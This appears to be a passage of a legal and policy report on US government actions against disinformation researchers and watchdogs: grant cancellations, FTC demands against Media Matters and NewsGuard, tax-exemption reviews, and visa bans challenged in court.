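The administration's central legal argument is that nobody has a right to a federal research grant. Every government prefers some research to other research, and voters can reasonably expect a new administration to change what gets funded. In *National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* (1998), the Supreme Court let a federal agency consider standards of decency when it chose which artists to fund, and accepted that the government has more freedom as a funder than as a regulator. But the Court warned that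 the government may not use subsidies to penalise disfavoured viewpoints. In 2013 it ruled that Congress could not require charities working on HIV to adopt an official policy against prostitution as a condition of their grants.

An agency can therefore stop funding a subject, but the decision is harder to defend if it stops funding only one side. The NSF's misinformation policy is hard to classify. It excludes research that aims to combat misinformation, but a scholar who wants to show that the danger is exaggerated could presumably still apply, which looks like a choice between viewpoints. The government can reply that combating misinformation is an activity, and that it need not pay for an activity it believes leads to censorship.

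The main test so far is *Thakur v. Trump*, which mostly concerns DEI grants. Six University of California researchers, led by the physician Neeta Thakur, sued in June 2025 on behalf of colleagues who had lost grants when agencies ended them by form letter. Later that month Judge Rita Lin ordered the NSF and two other agencies to restore the grants. On 26 May 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed that the agencies had probably violated the First Amendment by ending grants over their perceived viewpoints, according to The Dispute Index's *Supreme Court turns away Trump appeal on UC research grant cuts* (2026).

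The researchers lost on their other main claim, that the terminations broke the Administrative Procedure Act, which forbids agencies to act arbitrarily. The Ninth Circuit held that this claim belongs in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears claims for money against the government and generally cannot order an agency to resume a grant. The Supreme Court had reasoned similarly in August 2025, when it voted five to four to let the NIH stop paying grants it had terminated.

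An agency's motive for ending a grant has therefore become very important. A grantee who can show that the agency was punishing a viewpoint can ask an ordinary federal judge to restore the grant, while one who can show only that the agency was careless or broke its own rules may have to seek money after the project has collapsed. To prove a viewpoint claim, grantees need evidence such as admissions about keywords and messages about White House lists.

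On 16 November 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the administration's appeal in *Thakur*, without an opinion or any noted dissent. LAist's *US Supreme Court rejects Trump's effort to impose DEI policies on UC* (2026) reported that this leaves in force orders to restore roughly $1 billion in University of California grants. The Court's refusal does not mean the justices agreed with the Ninth Circuit, which had decided only that the researchers were likely to win.

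The case continues before Judge Lin. The researchers want a final ruling without a trial, while the Justice Department argues that the First Amendment does not apply to competitively awarded grants, according to Law360's *DOJ Seeks To Beat UC Researchers' Challenge Of Grant Axings*. The researchers have settled their claims over Environmental Protection Agency grants, and the judge has yet to rule on those over Energy Department grants. Other scientists brought a similar proposed class action against the NIH in September 2026, according to Law360's *NIH Grant Terminations Violate First Amendment, Court Told*.

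Most disinformation researchers have gained little from *Thakur* directly, because it covers only the University of California. The court's orders did not restore Fazio's grant at Vanderbilt or Van Alstyne's in Boston.

### New rules for choosing grants

In May 2026, OMB and 41 agencies proposed a regulation that would build the administration's approach into the general rules for federal grants. Senior appointees would review awards before an agency makes them, using their own judgement rather than deferring to peer reviewers. Where applicable, a discretionary grant would have to "demonstrably advance the President's policy priorities", according to CRS's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026). An agency could also end or suspend a grant whenever it decided this was in its own interest.

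For disinformation researchers, the review by appointees probably matters more than the wider power to end grants. Agencies already claim broad power to do so, and in *Thakur* the courts protected only grants that agencies had approved. A researcher whose proposal an appointee rejects has no grant for a court to restore and may never learn why it was rejected.

Supporters want elected officials to have more control over public money. Representative Brian Babin, the Republican who chairs the House science committee, suggested at the July hearing that the NSF's expert review is biased because academics lean liberal, and asked how the new rules would restore accountability to voters. His concern is legitimate, since peer reviewers are unelected and tend to share the assumptions of their field. But appointees have political leanings too, and they usually know less about the science. *The Trump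 Administration Seeks to End Nonpartisan Grantmaking*, from the left-leaning Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank, describes the rule as a way to enforce across the government what the administration had so far done through orders and one-off cancellations.

OMB may also lack the authority to bind universities and other grantees. It relies mainly on a 1990 law that lets it set financial management policy for the executive branch. CRS points out that this law does not expressly extend that power to grantees, and found no federal court that had interpreted the law on that question.

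OMB meant to finish the rule by 1 October 2026, but Congress blocked it through 11 December with a clause in a stopgap funding law signed on 2 September. The law passed by 90 votes to 6 in the Senate and 370 to 48 in the House, according to Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026). Those margins overstate opposition to the rule, because the law also kept the government open.

In early December no proposed funding bill contained language to extend the block, according to the campaign page *Urge Congress to Block the OMB Rule and Support Science*, although Senator Susan Collins, a Republican, and some House Democrats supported an extension. Stand Up for Science Foundation's *The Year-End Pile-Up* explains that if the block lapses, OMB can publish a final rule once it has dealt with roughly 497,000 public comments, and the rule could generally take effect 30 days later. Some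 agencies are already writing parts of the rule into their policies, although the NSF removed the provisions that rested solely on OMB's proposal from its own draft guidance, according to AIBS's *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule* (2026). AIBS is an association of biologists that opposes the rule.

An agency can also shrink a field by making fewer new grants. Over the past year the NSF withheld $1.4 billion that Congress had intended for research, about a fifth of its main research budget, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Diverted $1.4 Billion in Science Funds* (2026). This money is separate from the terminated grants. According to Grant Witness figures that Whitesides cited at the July hearing, the number of NSF grants fell by 55% between the 2024 and 2026 fiscal years, and their total value fell by 30%. Kratsios said he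 wanted the numbers to rise again.

In November 2026, researchers sued over a plan to phase out the NSF office that funds 64% of American social science research, according to Law360's *National Science Foundation Sued Over Plan To Defund Unit*. Much disinformation research is social science, so the closure could do that research more lasting damage than the 2025 cancellations did. But a cut to whole disciplines is much harder to describe as retaliation against disinformation researchers.

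### The federal offices that used the research

While cutting grants, the administration closed or shrank the federal offices that had worked with these researchers. In February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI task force on foreign influence. In April Secretary of State Marco Rubio shut what remained of the State Department's work against foreign disinformation, which the Global Engagement Center had once led. CISA put 130 employees on leave and reviewed its election work, according to *Fantasy Becomes Reality as Trump Takes Revenge on Disinformation Researchers* (Jackson and Iyer, 2025), a commentary strongly opposed to the cuts. In August Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, announced her office would wind down its Foreign Malign Influence Center and move the center's core functions elsewhere.

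Rubio's reason was that the State Department office had spent millions of dollars to "actively silence and censor the voices of Americans". The complaint has some basis, since the Global Engagement Center submitted reports to the Election Integrity Partnership in 2020. But these offices existed mainly to deal with foreign governments, as CISA and the FBI did over the Iranian emails of 2020. Researchers who uncovered something similar today would have fewer officials to tell, but critics would also find it harder to accuse them of working for the government.

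The Pentagon had both funded and used this kind of research. It made deep cuts to the Minerva Research Initiative, which had paid for social science relevant to national security since 2008. In one Minerva study, Catherine Luther and Brandon Prins of the University of Tennessee documented how Russia stirred up anti-American feeling in international media before it invaded Ukraine in 2022.

### Have private foundations replaced the money?

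It is unclear how much of the lost money foundations have replaced, because they announce their grants separately and under different headings. In May 2025 Myers described researchers scrambling to find new funders for half-finished projects, and predicted that the field would wither without government support. That was a month after the cancellations began, too early to know what donors would do.

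Several funds help researchers who come under attack, particularly with legal costs. Jackson and Iyer call these funds necessary but insufficient, and compare relying on them to buying more ambulances to prevent car crashes. A legal defence fund can keep a researcher out of financial trouble, but it does not pay for data, students or the rest of an interrupted study.

Donors can give large sums to a cause they favour. In half a year, METR raised commitments worth more than three-quarters as much as the cancelled social science grants, but its donors were paying for AI evaluation. Private funding also gives researchers less legal protection. If a foundation drops a topic because its trustees have become nervous, the researcher cannot challenge that decision as viewpoint discrimination.

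## What can an official investigation do to a watchdog organisation?

An agency can put pressure on a watchdog organisation by investigating it, even if the organisation has never applied for a grant. Watchdog organisations are non-profits and companies that monitor governments, platforms or other media from outside and publish what they find. In May 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition and consumer protection law, sent compulsory demands for documents to Media Matters for America, a left-leaning non-profit that monitors conservative media, and to NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. The FTC withdrew both demands within a year and brought no case against either organisation. By then both had spent heavily on lawyers, and Media Matters had dropped some of its reporting.

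### What a demand costs

A recipient who refuses to comply with a civil investigative demand faces no penalty until the FTC wins a federal court order. But the costs start much earlier, because the recipient needs lawyers to negotiate over the demand and staff to search years of files.

NewsGuard co-operated for months. It handed over 41,183 pages and met FTC staff at least ten times, according to FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson in *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand* (March 2026). NewsGuard said its legal costs exceeded 28% of its revenue from the advertising service under investigation. Its total revenue is larger, since it also sells subscriptions and licenses its data. Ferguson replied that every such demand costs its recipient money and that courts treat this as an ordinary burden. He is right about the law, but a large advertising agency can bear the expense much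 more easily than a small ratings company.

An investigation also affects people who deal with the target. The FTC asked NewsGuard to identify its customers, some of whom might not want the agency to know their names. The agency also asked Media Matters for its communications with anyone connected to 13 other groups that track or rate misinformation, hate speech and similar content. Anyone at those groups who emailed Media Matters could expect the FTC to read the message.

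### The demand to Media Matters

In November 2023 Media Matters reported that X, formerly Twitter, had shown large companies' advertisements next to antisemitic posts, and that its owner, Elon Musk, had endorsed an antisemitic conspiracy theory. Musk promised a "thermonuclear lawsuit", and X sued within days. *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2025), an order from the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., describes what followed. Stephen Miller, then a private citizen and now the White House deputy chief of staff, wrote on X that fraud was illegal and that there were more than two dozen conservative state attorneys general. Missouri's attorney general replied within hours that his team was looking into the matter, and the Texas attorney general announced an investigation the next day. Federal courts later blocked both states' demands for documents, finding that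 they were likely retaliation.

The FTC then sent Media Matters a 16-page demand on 20 May 2025. It covered 20 categories of information, including how Media Matters evaluates news sources, its studies of social media advertising with the underlying data and code, its budgets, and all the documents exchanged in its litigation with X over advertiser boycotts. By law the FTC must state what violation it suspects and which law that would break. The demand did not include this, and the FTC added an explanation seven weeks later, after Media Matters had sued. Media Matters also argued that the FTC has no authority over a non-profit, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission*.

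The FTC suspected that advertisers and their agencies had used shared lists of sites that were not "brand safe" to co-ordinate boycotts. A company may stop advertising on a site for any reason, but the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bars competitors from agreeing with each other to withhold their business. The FTC sent 17 demands to agencies, trade associations, rating companies and advocacy groups.

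The theory is a reasonable basis for an investigation, since competitors could use a shared list to organise a boycott. But an advertiser who reads a critical article and independently decides to leave X has not joined a conspiracy, and the First Amendment protects whoever wrote the article. The FTC therefore had good reason to ask about agreements between advertisers, but its reason for asking how Media Matters judges a news source was much less obvious.

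### Was it retaliation?

Anyone who receives an FTC demand must normally wait for the agency to go to court before challenging it. The D.C. Circuit makes an exception when a sweeping demand is already harming the recipient's speech. Without this exception, an agency could leave a demand on a critic in place for years without a judge ever reviewing it.

Media Matters' staff described the harm in sworn statements. Some groups that used to work with the organisation had stopped communicating with it, and fewer invited it to join campaigns. Any article that mentioned the FTC needed extra editing, and Media Matters had decided not to report on the conditions the FTC set for a large advertising merger. It was also struggling to keep staff and doing less research. This is unusually direct evidence of a chilling effect, because it includes a specific story that a newsroom gave up. The evidence comes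 from the organisation's own employees and was not tested at trial, but the FTC did not dispute these effects at that stage and instead called them self-inflicted. The judges disagreed, because an organisation can reasonably avoid creating records that it may have to hand over.

To prove retaliation, Media Matters had to show that the First Amendment protected its speech, that the FTC's action would deter a person of ordinary firmness from speaking again, and that the speech caused the action. In a preliminary ruling on 15 August 2025, Judge Sparkle Sooknanan found that Media Matters was likely to succeed and barred the FTC from enforcing the demand. Techdirt's *Federal Judge Delivers Judicial Smackdown To FTC’s Politically Motivated Attack On Media* (2025), a fiercely critical commentary, quotes the ruling's central finding that "retaliatory animus was the but-for cause" of the demand, meaning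 that the FTC would not have issued it without the wish to retaliate.

In October the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to leave the injunction in place during the appeal. The majority relied on a combination of facts. Officials and X had pursued Media Matters almost continuously since the article. The demand was very broad and came without the required explanation. Before becoming chairman, Ferguson had said the FTC should take "investigative steps" because progressives "fighting disinformation" would not give up after the election. He then hired three senior staff who had publicly attacked Media Matters, including one who had called it "scum of the earth".

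Judge Justin Walker dissented, pointing out that the article was 18 months old and did not mention the FTC, and that no decision-maker at the agency had said anything about Media Matters before the investigation. In Walker's reading, Ferguson believed that Biden officials had censored social media users and feared they would now try to do the same from the private sector, through collusive boycotts. This is a plausible account of Ferguson's beliefs, and it shows how the older dispute over the Election Integrity Partnership could lead to an antitrust investigation.

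The best test would be to compare the 17 demands. If advertising agencies received equally broad ones, the FTC probably did not single out Media Matters. The FTC told the court about the other demands but did not show that they were as broad. Ferguson later offered one comparison, noting that the demand to NewsGuard had 31 specifications and the one to the Global Disinformation Index had 29. But that organisation also rates news sites, so the comparison does not tell us how the FTC treated the agencies. The Global Disinformation Index brought its own suit against the FTC in November 2025, as FIRE and ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) notes. (FIRE is a free-speech group that also represents NewsGuard.)

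The appeal ended without a full ruling. Dreid (2026) writes in *DC Circ. Digs Into FTC Rationale For Media Matters Probe* that the judges "tore into" the FTC's lawyer at the hearing on 13 April 2026. A week later the FTC asked to drop its appeal because it had withdrawn the demand, and the court dismissed the case on 4 May, according to the ACLU of D.C.'s *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2026). According to Media Matters (2026), the FTC promised in a settlement never to issue a similar demand to the group and confirmed in writing that it was not the target of any investigation. Media Matters called the result a "complete and total victory" and a roadmap for other organisations.

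The outcome is good for Media Matters but a limited precedent. The October 2025 order, which remains the last appellate ruling, stressed that the facts were "presumably unique" and that Media Matters would face "daunting legal hurdles" at trial. The Supreme Court has never decided whether a retaliatory investigation can violate the First Amendment by itself. The appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama has held that it cannot, while the one for the western states has left room for extreme cases. A watchdog in Atlanta would therefore have a much harder case than one in Washington.

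### NewsGuard and the problem of proving harm

NewsGuard rates more than 35,000 publishers. The FTC demanded documents about its ratings and methods going back to January 2018. In January 2026 FTC staff narrowed the demand and accepted that NewsGuard had already met most of it. The company petitioned the FTC to cancel the rest and sued on 6 February. In its complaint, NewsGuard (2026) accuses the agency of designing the demand to "burden and bleed" it.

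NewsGuard had stronger evidence of hostility than Media Matters did, because Ferguson had attacked it by name. In November 2024, while still an ordinary commissioner, he wrote on X that NewsGuard and the Global Disinformation Index had led "collusive ad-boycotts" to censor conservative and independent media. NewsGuard calls the charge of bias a misconception and notes that a left-wing site, Consortium News, also sued it, unsuccessfully. That suit makes it less likely that NewsGuard is simply campaigning against conservatives, though it does not prove that the ratings are fair.

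Ferguson wrote the FTC's order rejecting the petition. He was ruling on whether his own statements showed bias, so the order is best read as the agency's defence. He argues that officials may announce what they plan to investigate, and that the FTC also sent demands to recipients who had never rated a news site. He also points out that NewsGuard, unlike Media Matters, could not name a particular article or rating that had provoked the FTC.

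Ferguson's most effective argument was that NewsGuard had not reported any change in its journalism. Media Matters, by contrast, could describe the stories it had dropped. A publisher can sue without having stopped publishing, but if it carries on as normal, it has less evidence of harm to show a judge than one that cuts its coverage.

The FTC dropped its demand for NewsGuard's records on 16 April 2026. Soon afterwards, Judge Dabney Friedrich refused to issue a preliminary injunction. A lawyer for NewsGuard told the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker that the judge refused because the company had not shown irreparable harm, meaning damage that a later judgment could not repair (*FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*). NewsGuard may ask for an injunction again, but it appealed at once. In June it argued that the financial burden itself restricts its speech, according to MLex's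 *NewsGuard tells US appeals court FTC seeks to restrict speech through probe* (2026).

The D.C. Circuit heard the appeal on 6 October 2026. Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that judges pressed NewsGuard's lawyer on what kind of harm the investigation and the merger settlement had caused. No decision had appeared by early December.

### How a settlement with another company can cut off customers

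NewsGuard's remaining complaint is about restrictions on its customers. Some advertising agencies use outside ratings to avoid placing their clients' advertisements on sites they consider unreliable. Omnicom, one of the largest agencies, needed the FTC's approval to buy its rival Interpublic. The FTC gave it in June 2025 on condition that the merged company make no agreements with others to direct advertising according to a publisher's political or ideological viewpoint.

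A company that says its criteria are apolitical might have been able to accept the original wording. But Newsmax, GB News and other commenters, mostly conservative, told the FTC that it might be too weak. In September the agency expanded its definition of viewpoints to include those on "the veracity of news reporting" and "adherence to journalistic standards or ethics", which is very close to a description of what NewsGuard sells.

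In April 2026 three more agency groups, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis, accepted nearly identical terms in a settlement. The agencies may still use such criteria if an advertiser explicitly asks, so NewsGuard can try to persuade advertisers one at a time. But it can no longer expect the agencies to apply its ratings by default.

The agencies had little reason to resist, because Omnicom wanted a merger worth far more to it than any ratings service. NewsGuard was not a party to the deal, so it could not negotiate the terms and had to bring its own lawsuit to challenge them. The NRA was in a similar position in the Vullo case, because its insurers had made the promise to the regulator. The Supreme Court still let the NRA's First Amendment claim go ahead.

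Ferguson defends the Omnicom condition as ordinary merger control, because a boycott is easier to organise among fewer, larger agencies and the condition covers every rating company without naming NewsGuard. The concern about concentration is legitimate, but the FTC could have met it by forbidding agencies to co-ordinate with each other. The FTC also restricted an agency acting alone from buying an outside opinion on a news site's accuracy. In its complaint, NewsGuard puts its share of the brand-safety market at under 0.1%, and Techdirt's *Newsmax Didn’t Like Its NewsGuard Rating, So The FTC Attacked NewsGuard* (2026) repeats the figure. If that is right, NewsGuard was an unlikely hub for an industry-wide boycott.

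The FTC also weakened its position when it withdrew the demand. It told the court that the April settlement had "resolved the issues related to NewsGuard" behind the investigation, which suggests that the restrictions were at least partly about NewsGuard. The R Street Institute's *A First Amendment Win* points out that these restrictions remain in force. Because NewsGuard makes its money by selling ratings, they may well matter more to it than the demand did.

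### X's lawsuits and Media Matters' layoffs

Media Matters spent about $15 million on legal fees in 20 months, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *Top Liberal Group Falls Into Crisis* (2025). That is about $750,000 a month. The total covers Musk's lawsuits and other investigations as well as the FTC's. The FTC's demand was only two months old when the Times published the figure, so most of the money must have gone on the other disputes.

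The layoffs also fit the private lawsuits better than the FTC's demand. Common Dreams reported that Media Matters let more than a dozen people go a few months after X sued, which was long before the demand. The Washington Times (2025) reports further layoffs in May 2025, the month the demand arrived. *Media Matters' Musk Mayhem* (Darcy, 2026) ties another round by June 2026, after the FTC had settled, to the continuing fight with Musk. The lost partners and abandoned stories described in the sworn statements are therefore the clearest evidence against the FTC.

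X and its subsidiaries sued Media Matters in Texas, Ireland and Singapore and threatened to sue in Britain. They allege that Media Matters manipulated the platform to produce misleading results that drove advertisers away, according to Michigan Public (2025). In April 2025 a federal judge in California preliminarily blocked this campaign, finding it almost certain that X had sued in several places more to bully Media Matters than to enforce its rights. The Texas suit was still going a year later, according to MediaPost's *FTC Withdraws Demand For Information From NewsGuard*. Settlement talks had collapsed after Musk's side demanded a full retraction, the group's assets and its dissolution, according to The Advocate, which cites the Times.

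In 2023, X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that had reported on hate speech on the platform. A federal judge in California dismissed the case in March 2024, concluding that X wanted to punish the group for its speech. X appealed.

X's targets cannot sue a private company for First Amendment retaliation, so they have to rely on the weaknesses in its claims and on state anti-SLAPP laws, which protect against lawsuits meant to silence critics. A private suit can also be harder to end. The FTC could withdraw its demand when the appeal went badly, and officials have to justify themselves to judges and Congress, but a very rich owner can keep paying lawyers as long as the court lets the case continue.

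### Tax status

Most American non-profits that do research or education are exempt from income tax under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, and their donors can deduct what they give. Losing the exemption would drive many donors away, and even a rumour of an audit may worry them.

On 27 August 2026 the New York Post reported that Treasury officials were reviewing the tax exemptions of left-leaning groups and drawing up a "blueprint" for revoking some of them. It named the Open Society Foundations, the Southern Poverty Law Center and the Council on American-Islamic Relations, and said officials wanted to finish much of the work before the November elections. In a letter of 2 September, members of the Senate Finance Committee (2026) repeated these claims and demanded the blueprint, but they were relying on the newspaper and had not seen the document themselves. The head of the Internal Revenue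 Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, had testified earlier in the year that the agency had never acted on the president's criticisms of his opponents.

Section 7217 of the tax code forbids senior executive branch officials to ask the IRS, directly or indirectly, to start or stop an audit of a particular taxpayer. An IRS employee who receives such a request must report it to the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration. A wilful violation can bring up to five years in prison. The law makes an exception for some written requests by the Treasury secretary that follow from a change in tax policy, and the senators asked whether Treasury was relying on it. The IRS can still audit a group on its own initiative if it suspects a real breach. The law protects groups of any political leaning, and the senators recalled the dispute of 2013, when conservative groups complained about how the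 IRS had handled their applications for tax exemption.

The letter names no disinformation or AI safety research organisation as a target of the reported plan, and there is no public evidence that one is. This is only mildly reassuring, because the Post also mentioned other, unnamed groups, and tax records are confidential. Researchers could still suffer indirectly if a foundation that supports them lost its tax exemption. House Administration Committee Democrats' *Silenced, Sidelined and Under Threat* (2026) treats pressure from the IRS as part of a wider campaign against non-profits, but it is a partisan document published two months before an election.

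### What legal help can and cannot do

Outside legal help can determine whether a watchdog fights in court. FIRE brought NewsGuard's lawsuit, and the Washington Litigation Group represented Media Matters in its appeal. Targets who get to court often do well. Reuters counted 75 rulings against the second Trump administration in 93 First Amendment cases by August 2026, according to Reason. That rate probably overstates the average target's chances, since people with strong evidence are more likely to sue.

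Help with legal fees solves only some of the problems an investigation causes. NewsGuard's staff still had to find the documents, and a defence fund cannot make an advertising agency buy NewsGuard's ratings. The damage also happens faster than courts act. Media Matters waited almost three months for its injunction, and by then some of its partners had stopped writing.

Insurance has similar limits. A media liability policy can pay, up to a fixed sum, to defend a lawsuit over something the insured published. Whether it also covers the cost of answering a government demand depends on the wording, because an agency can send one without alleging wrongdoing. After a large claim, an insurer may raise the price or decline to renew. Few policies that a small non-profit could afford would cover $750,000 a month for long.

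## Can a government exclude or deport people for studying online speech?

Some of the people who study American platforms are noncitizens who need the government's permission to enter or stay in the United States. In 2025 the State Department announced that it would refuse visas to foreigners it considered complicit in censoring Americans. By December it was applying that label to people who rate news sites or report on hate speech. A federal judge suspended the policy in July 2026 because it probably violated the First Amendment, but the suspension is temporary and does not give anyone a right to enter the country.

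### What immigration law allows

*Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026), the main ruling on the policy, describes the government's powers. The case was decided by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. The secretary of state may exclude a foreigner whose entry or planned activities could have "potentially serious adverse foreign policy consequences". Officials call this ground "3C", after its paragraph in the immigration statute. A similar provision lets the government deport foreigners already living in the country, including permanent residents.

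Congress limited both powers. The secretary generally cannot exclude or deport people for beliefs, statements or associations that would be lawful in the United States. He can make an exception for an individual only if he personally decides that the person's presence would compromise a "compelling" foreign policy interest, and he must then give four congressional committees the person's name and his reasons.

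### From foreign officials to fact-checkers

In January 2025 President Trump told senior officials to recommend action against foreign nationals who undermine Americans' constitutional rights, including freedom of speech. Secretary of State Marco Rubio responded on 28 May with visa restrictions on "foreign officials" responsible for censoring speech in the United States. The internal memo behind the announcement was broader, covering any foreigner "responsible for, or complicit in" censorship and the person's immediate family. But its examples all involved state power, such as threatening to arrest people for what they do on American platforms, fining the platforms or detaining their employees.

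The department first used the policy against people who fit those examples. In July it revoked the visas of a Brazilian Supreme Court justice, several of his colleagues and some family members over the court proceedings against former president Jair Bolsonaro.

On 2 December the department reportedly sent consular officers a cable extending the policy to private employment, specifically to applicants for H-1B visas, which technology companies typically use to hire foreign staff. Officers were to search CVs, LinkedIn profiles and media appearances for work on misinformation, fact-checking, content moderation, compliance or "trust and safety", the industry's name for dealing with abuse on a platform. If they found such work, they were to pursue a finding of ineligibility. The next day, Michigan Public reports, the department announced that H-1B applicants and their dependents would have to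 make their social media profiles public.

The department has acknowledged the cable but never released it, so the public knows its wording only from press reports. The jobs the cable lists have little to do with foreign governments. *Rubio Wanted To Ban ‘Censors’ From Entering The US* (Masnick, 2026), a commentary hostile to the policy, gives the example of a European who works to keep child sexual abuse material off the internet.

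### The five Europeans

On 5 December the European Commission fined X about $140 million under the DSA, and Rubio called the fine an attack on the American people. Sarah Rogers, one of his under secretaries, then recommended that he find two permanent residents deportable. He found Imran Ahmed deportable on 19 December. Four days later he barred Ahmed and four others from the country, accusing them of leading "organized efforts to coerce American platforms" into suppressing American views. The fine helps explain the timing of the bans, but not the cable, which was sent three days before the fine.

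Thierry Breton was the only one of the five whom Rubio named for something he had done in public office. Breton, then a European Commissioner, wrote to Elon Musk in 2024 to warn that X would face penalties under European law if it did not curb illegal content.

The others worked for private organisations. Ahmed runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, and the department objected to its reports on hate and disinformation and to its campaigns urging advertisers and platforms to act on them. The department named Clare Melford because the Global Disinformation Index, which she leads, had published ratings of news sites' risk of carrying disinformation. Josephine Ballon and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg work for HateAid, a German non-profit that helps victims of online abuse get the posts removed and take legal action.

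Melford's organisation had sued the Federal Trade Commission a month earlier, but there is no public evidence that the ban was a response to the lawsuit.

Ahmed had the most to lose because he lived in the United States as a permanent resident. The department gave him no advance notice. He sued in New York, and on 25 December a judge issued a temporary restraining order against his detention. The order did not decide whether Rubio could deport him. When the judge in the coalition's case described Ahmed's suit in July 2026, he cited no later ruling in it and expressed no view on whether the government could deport Ahmed.

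### The government's reasons

A foreign regulator can fine an American company for carrying posts that are lawful in the United States, and the company may find it easiest to remove them everywhere. An American whose post is removed this way cannot vote out the officials who oversee the regulator or sue them under the First Amendment. Refusing visas is one of the few ways to penalize foreign officials. Michigan Public quotes the State Department's argument that letting foreigners lead such censorship "would both insult and injure the American people".

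The evidence that Europe is doing this is mixed. The Commission fined X for breaking transparency rules, not for leaving posts up. The State Department itself reportedly looked for signs that EU member states were applying the DSA too broadly to censor online content, and found none. But that finding was about member states, not the Commission, which imposed the fine.

The administration also relied on the courts' traditional deference to the government on who may enter the country. In *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), American professors wanted to hear a Belgian Marxist whom the government had refused to admit. The Supreme Court required only a "facially legitimate and bona fide" reason for the refusal. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), it applied a similarly lenient standard to the president's restrictions on travellers from certain countries.

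### What the coalition's members stopped doing

The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, whose roughly 500 members in 47 countries include Ahmed's and Melford's organisations, sued on 9 March 2026. In its complaint, the Coalition (2026) argues that the government has left the scope of the policy unclear by not publishing the list of jobs that officers should look for.

The coalition first had to show that it had standing, the requirement that defeated the plaintiffs in *Murthy v. Missouri*. According to Law360's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio et al* (2026), the administration argued that the coalition had suffered no injury. Chief Judge James Boasberg asked whether the policy had impaired the coalition's own activities and whether the coalition had spent money to repair the damage rather than to campaign against the policy.

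Much of the answer came from members' sworn statements. Emma Briant, a British visiting associate professor at Notre Dame, said the policy had made her censor her writing and public speaking, and that she weighed the risk of detention even for invitations within the United States. A researcher identified as Member A had stopped traveling internationally for fear of being refused re-entry, and had given up a trip to the coalition's 2025 summit in Berlin for that reason. Member A had also moved to a behind-the-scenes role in the coalition's advocacy.

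Other members would not put their names to the coalition's report on the state of their field, or asked to be removed from its website. At the events that still took place, many no longer signed in or kept a shared record of their work. The coalition suspended its events in the United States and split its annual summit into one gathering there and one abroad, so that nobody had to cross the border. That will cost it tens of thousands of dollars. It also shelved workshops on getting access to data.

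These statements are stronger evidence that researchers went quiet than that they abandoned studies, because most concern travel, names and public appearances. The claim that some members narrowed their research is much less specific. The statements also come from people who wanted to win the case, and no trial has tested them. But the precautions have harmed the coalition, which makes the fear behind them more credible. An opinion piece in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) adds that AI researchers now worry about the immigration consequences of publishing, though this worry is harder to measure than cancelled travel.

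The government called the members' fear "ipse dixit anxiety", meaning that they had only their own word to support it. Boasberg disagreed because Rubio had already acted against the heads of two member organisations, warned others to "reverse course" and said he was ready to add names.

### How the judge tested the policy

The two sides disagreed about what the policy was. The administration said that its visa policy targeted people who help foreign governments to censor, and that Rubio's finding against Ahmed was a separate, individual decision. But in an administration memo, Rogers linked the finding to the "May 2025 3C policy", and she told Congress that Ahmed was one of the policy's targets. Boasberg therefore treated the visa refusals and the deportation finding as parts of a single policy.

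At the hearing in May, the government's lawyer, Zack Lindsey, said that independent researchers had nothing to fear. Boasberg asked whether it would "explode your argument" if officials were applying the policy to people outside its supposed limits. Lindsey replied that Ahmed had not been a target of the policy, according to techyes' *Citr rubio visa deportation misinformation research*.

Because the coalition was challenging the policy as a whole, Boasberg used the demanding test from *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court case about state social media laws. A judge must work out what a measure covers and which uses of it violate the First Amendment. The challenger wins only if those uses are substantial compared with the measure's plainly legitimate ones.

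Boasberg considered it legitimate to act against foreign officials who coerce American platforms, and thought the Brazilian visa decisions at least fit that description. Breton was a closer case, because he had written to Musk as a commissioner but had left office by the time of the ban. Boasberg contrasted these cases with the cable and the action against Ahmed, Melford, Ballon and von Hodenberg, whom the government had not connected to a foreign state's use of its power. When Boasberg pressed the point, the government's lawyer said that he did not have the full records and that it would be unfair to judge the policy by those examples.

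Boasberg concluded that the policy probably discriminated by viewpoint, because it threatened people who wanted platforms to moderate more but gave foreigners who wanted less moderation no comparable reason to worry. He doubted that the lenient standard for entry decisions applied to a policy that also threatened permanent residents and burdened an American organisation. He thought that even under that standard, calling lawful research censorship would not make it a legitimate reason for exclusion.

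The administration could still argue that a campaign to persuade advertisers to leave a website is more than an opinion, because it can cost the site money. But Americans may generally run such campaigns, and the test Congress set for foreigners' statements and associations is whether they would be lawful within the United States.

A higher court might question other parts of Boasberg's reasoning. He compared lawful and unlawful uses of the policy based on a few known cases and a cable he had not seen in full, and his opinion does not include a count of the visas officers refused because of the policy. His reasoning also depends heavily on his finding that there was only one policy. If an appeals court separated the visa rules from the action against Ahmed, the government could claim more deference for those rules. Some of the public criticism is weaker. The Internet Cases headline *Anti-Trump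 judge blocks visa policy designed to protect Americans from foreign censorship* attacks the judge's politics but does not explain what the four had done for any foreign government.

### What the ruling covers

On 14 July 2026 Boasberg stayed the policy, suspending it until the case ends. He did not issue an injunction, which is a direct order to officials. Immigration law restricts lower courts' power to grant injunctions against the deportation provisions, but the appeals court in Washington had held three weeks earlier that this restriction does not apply to stays. The stay also protects researchers outside the coalition.

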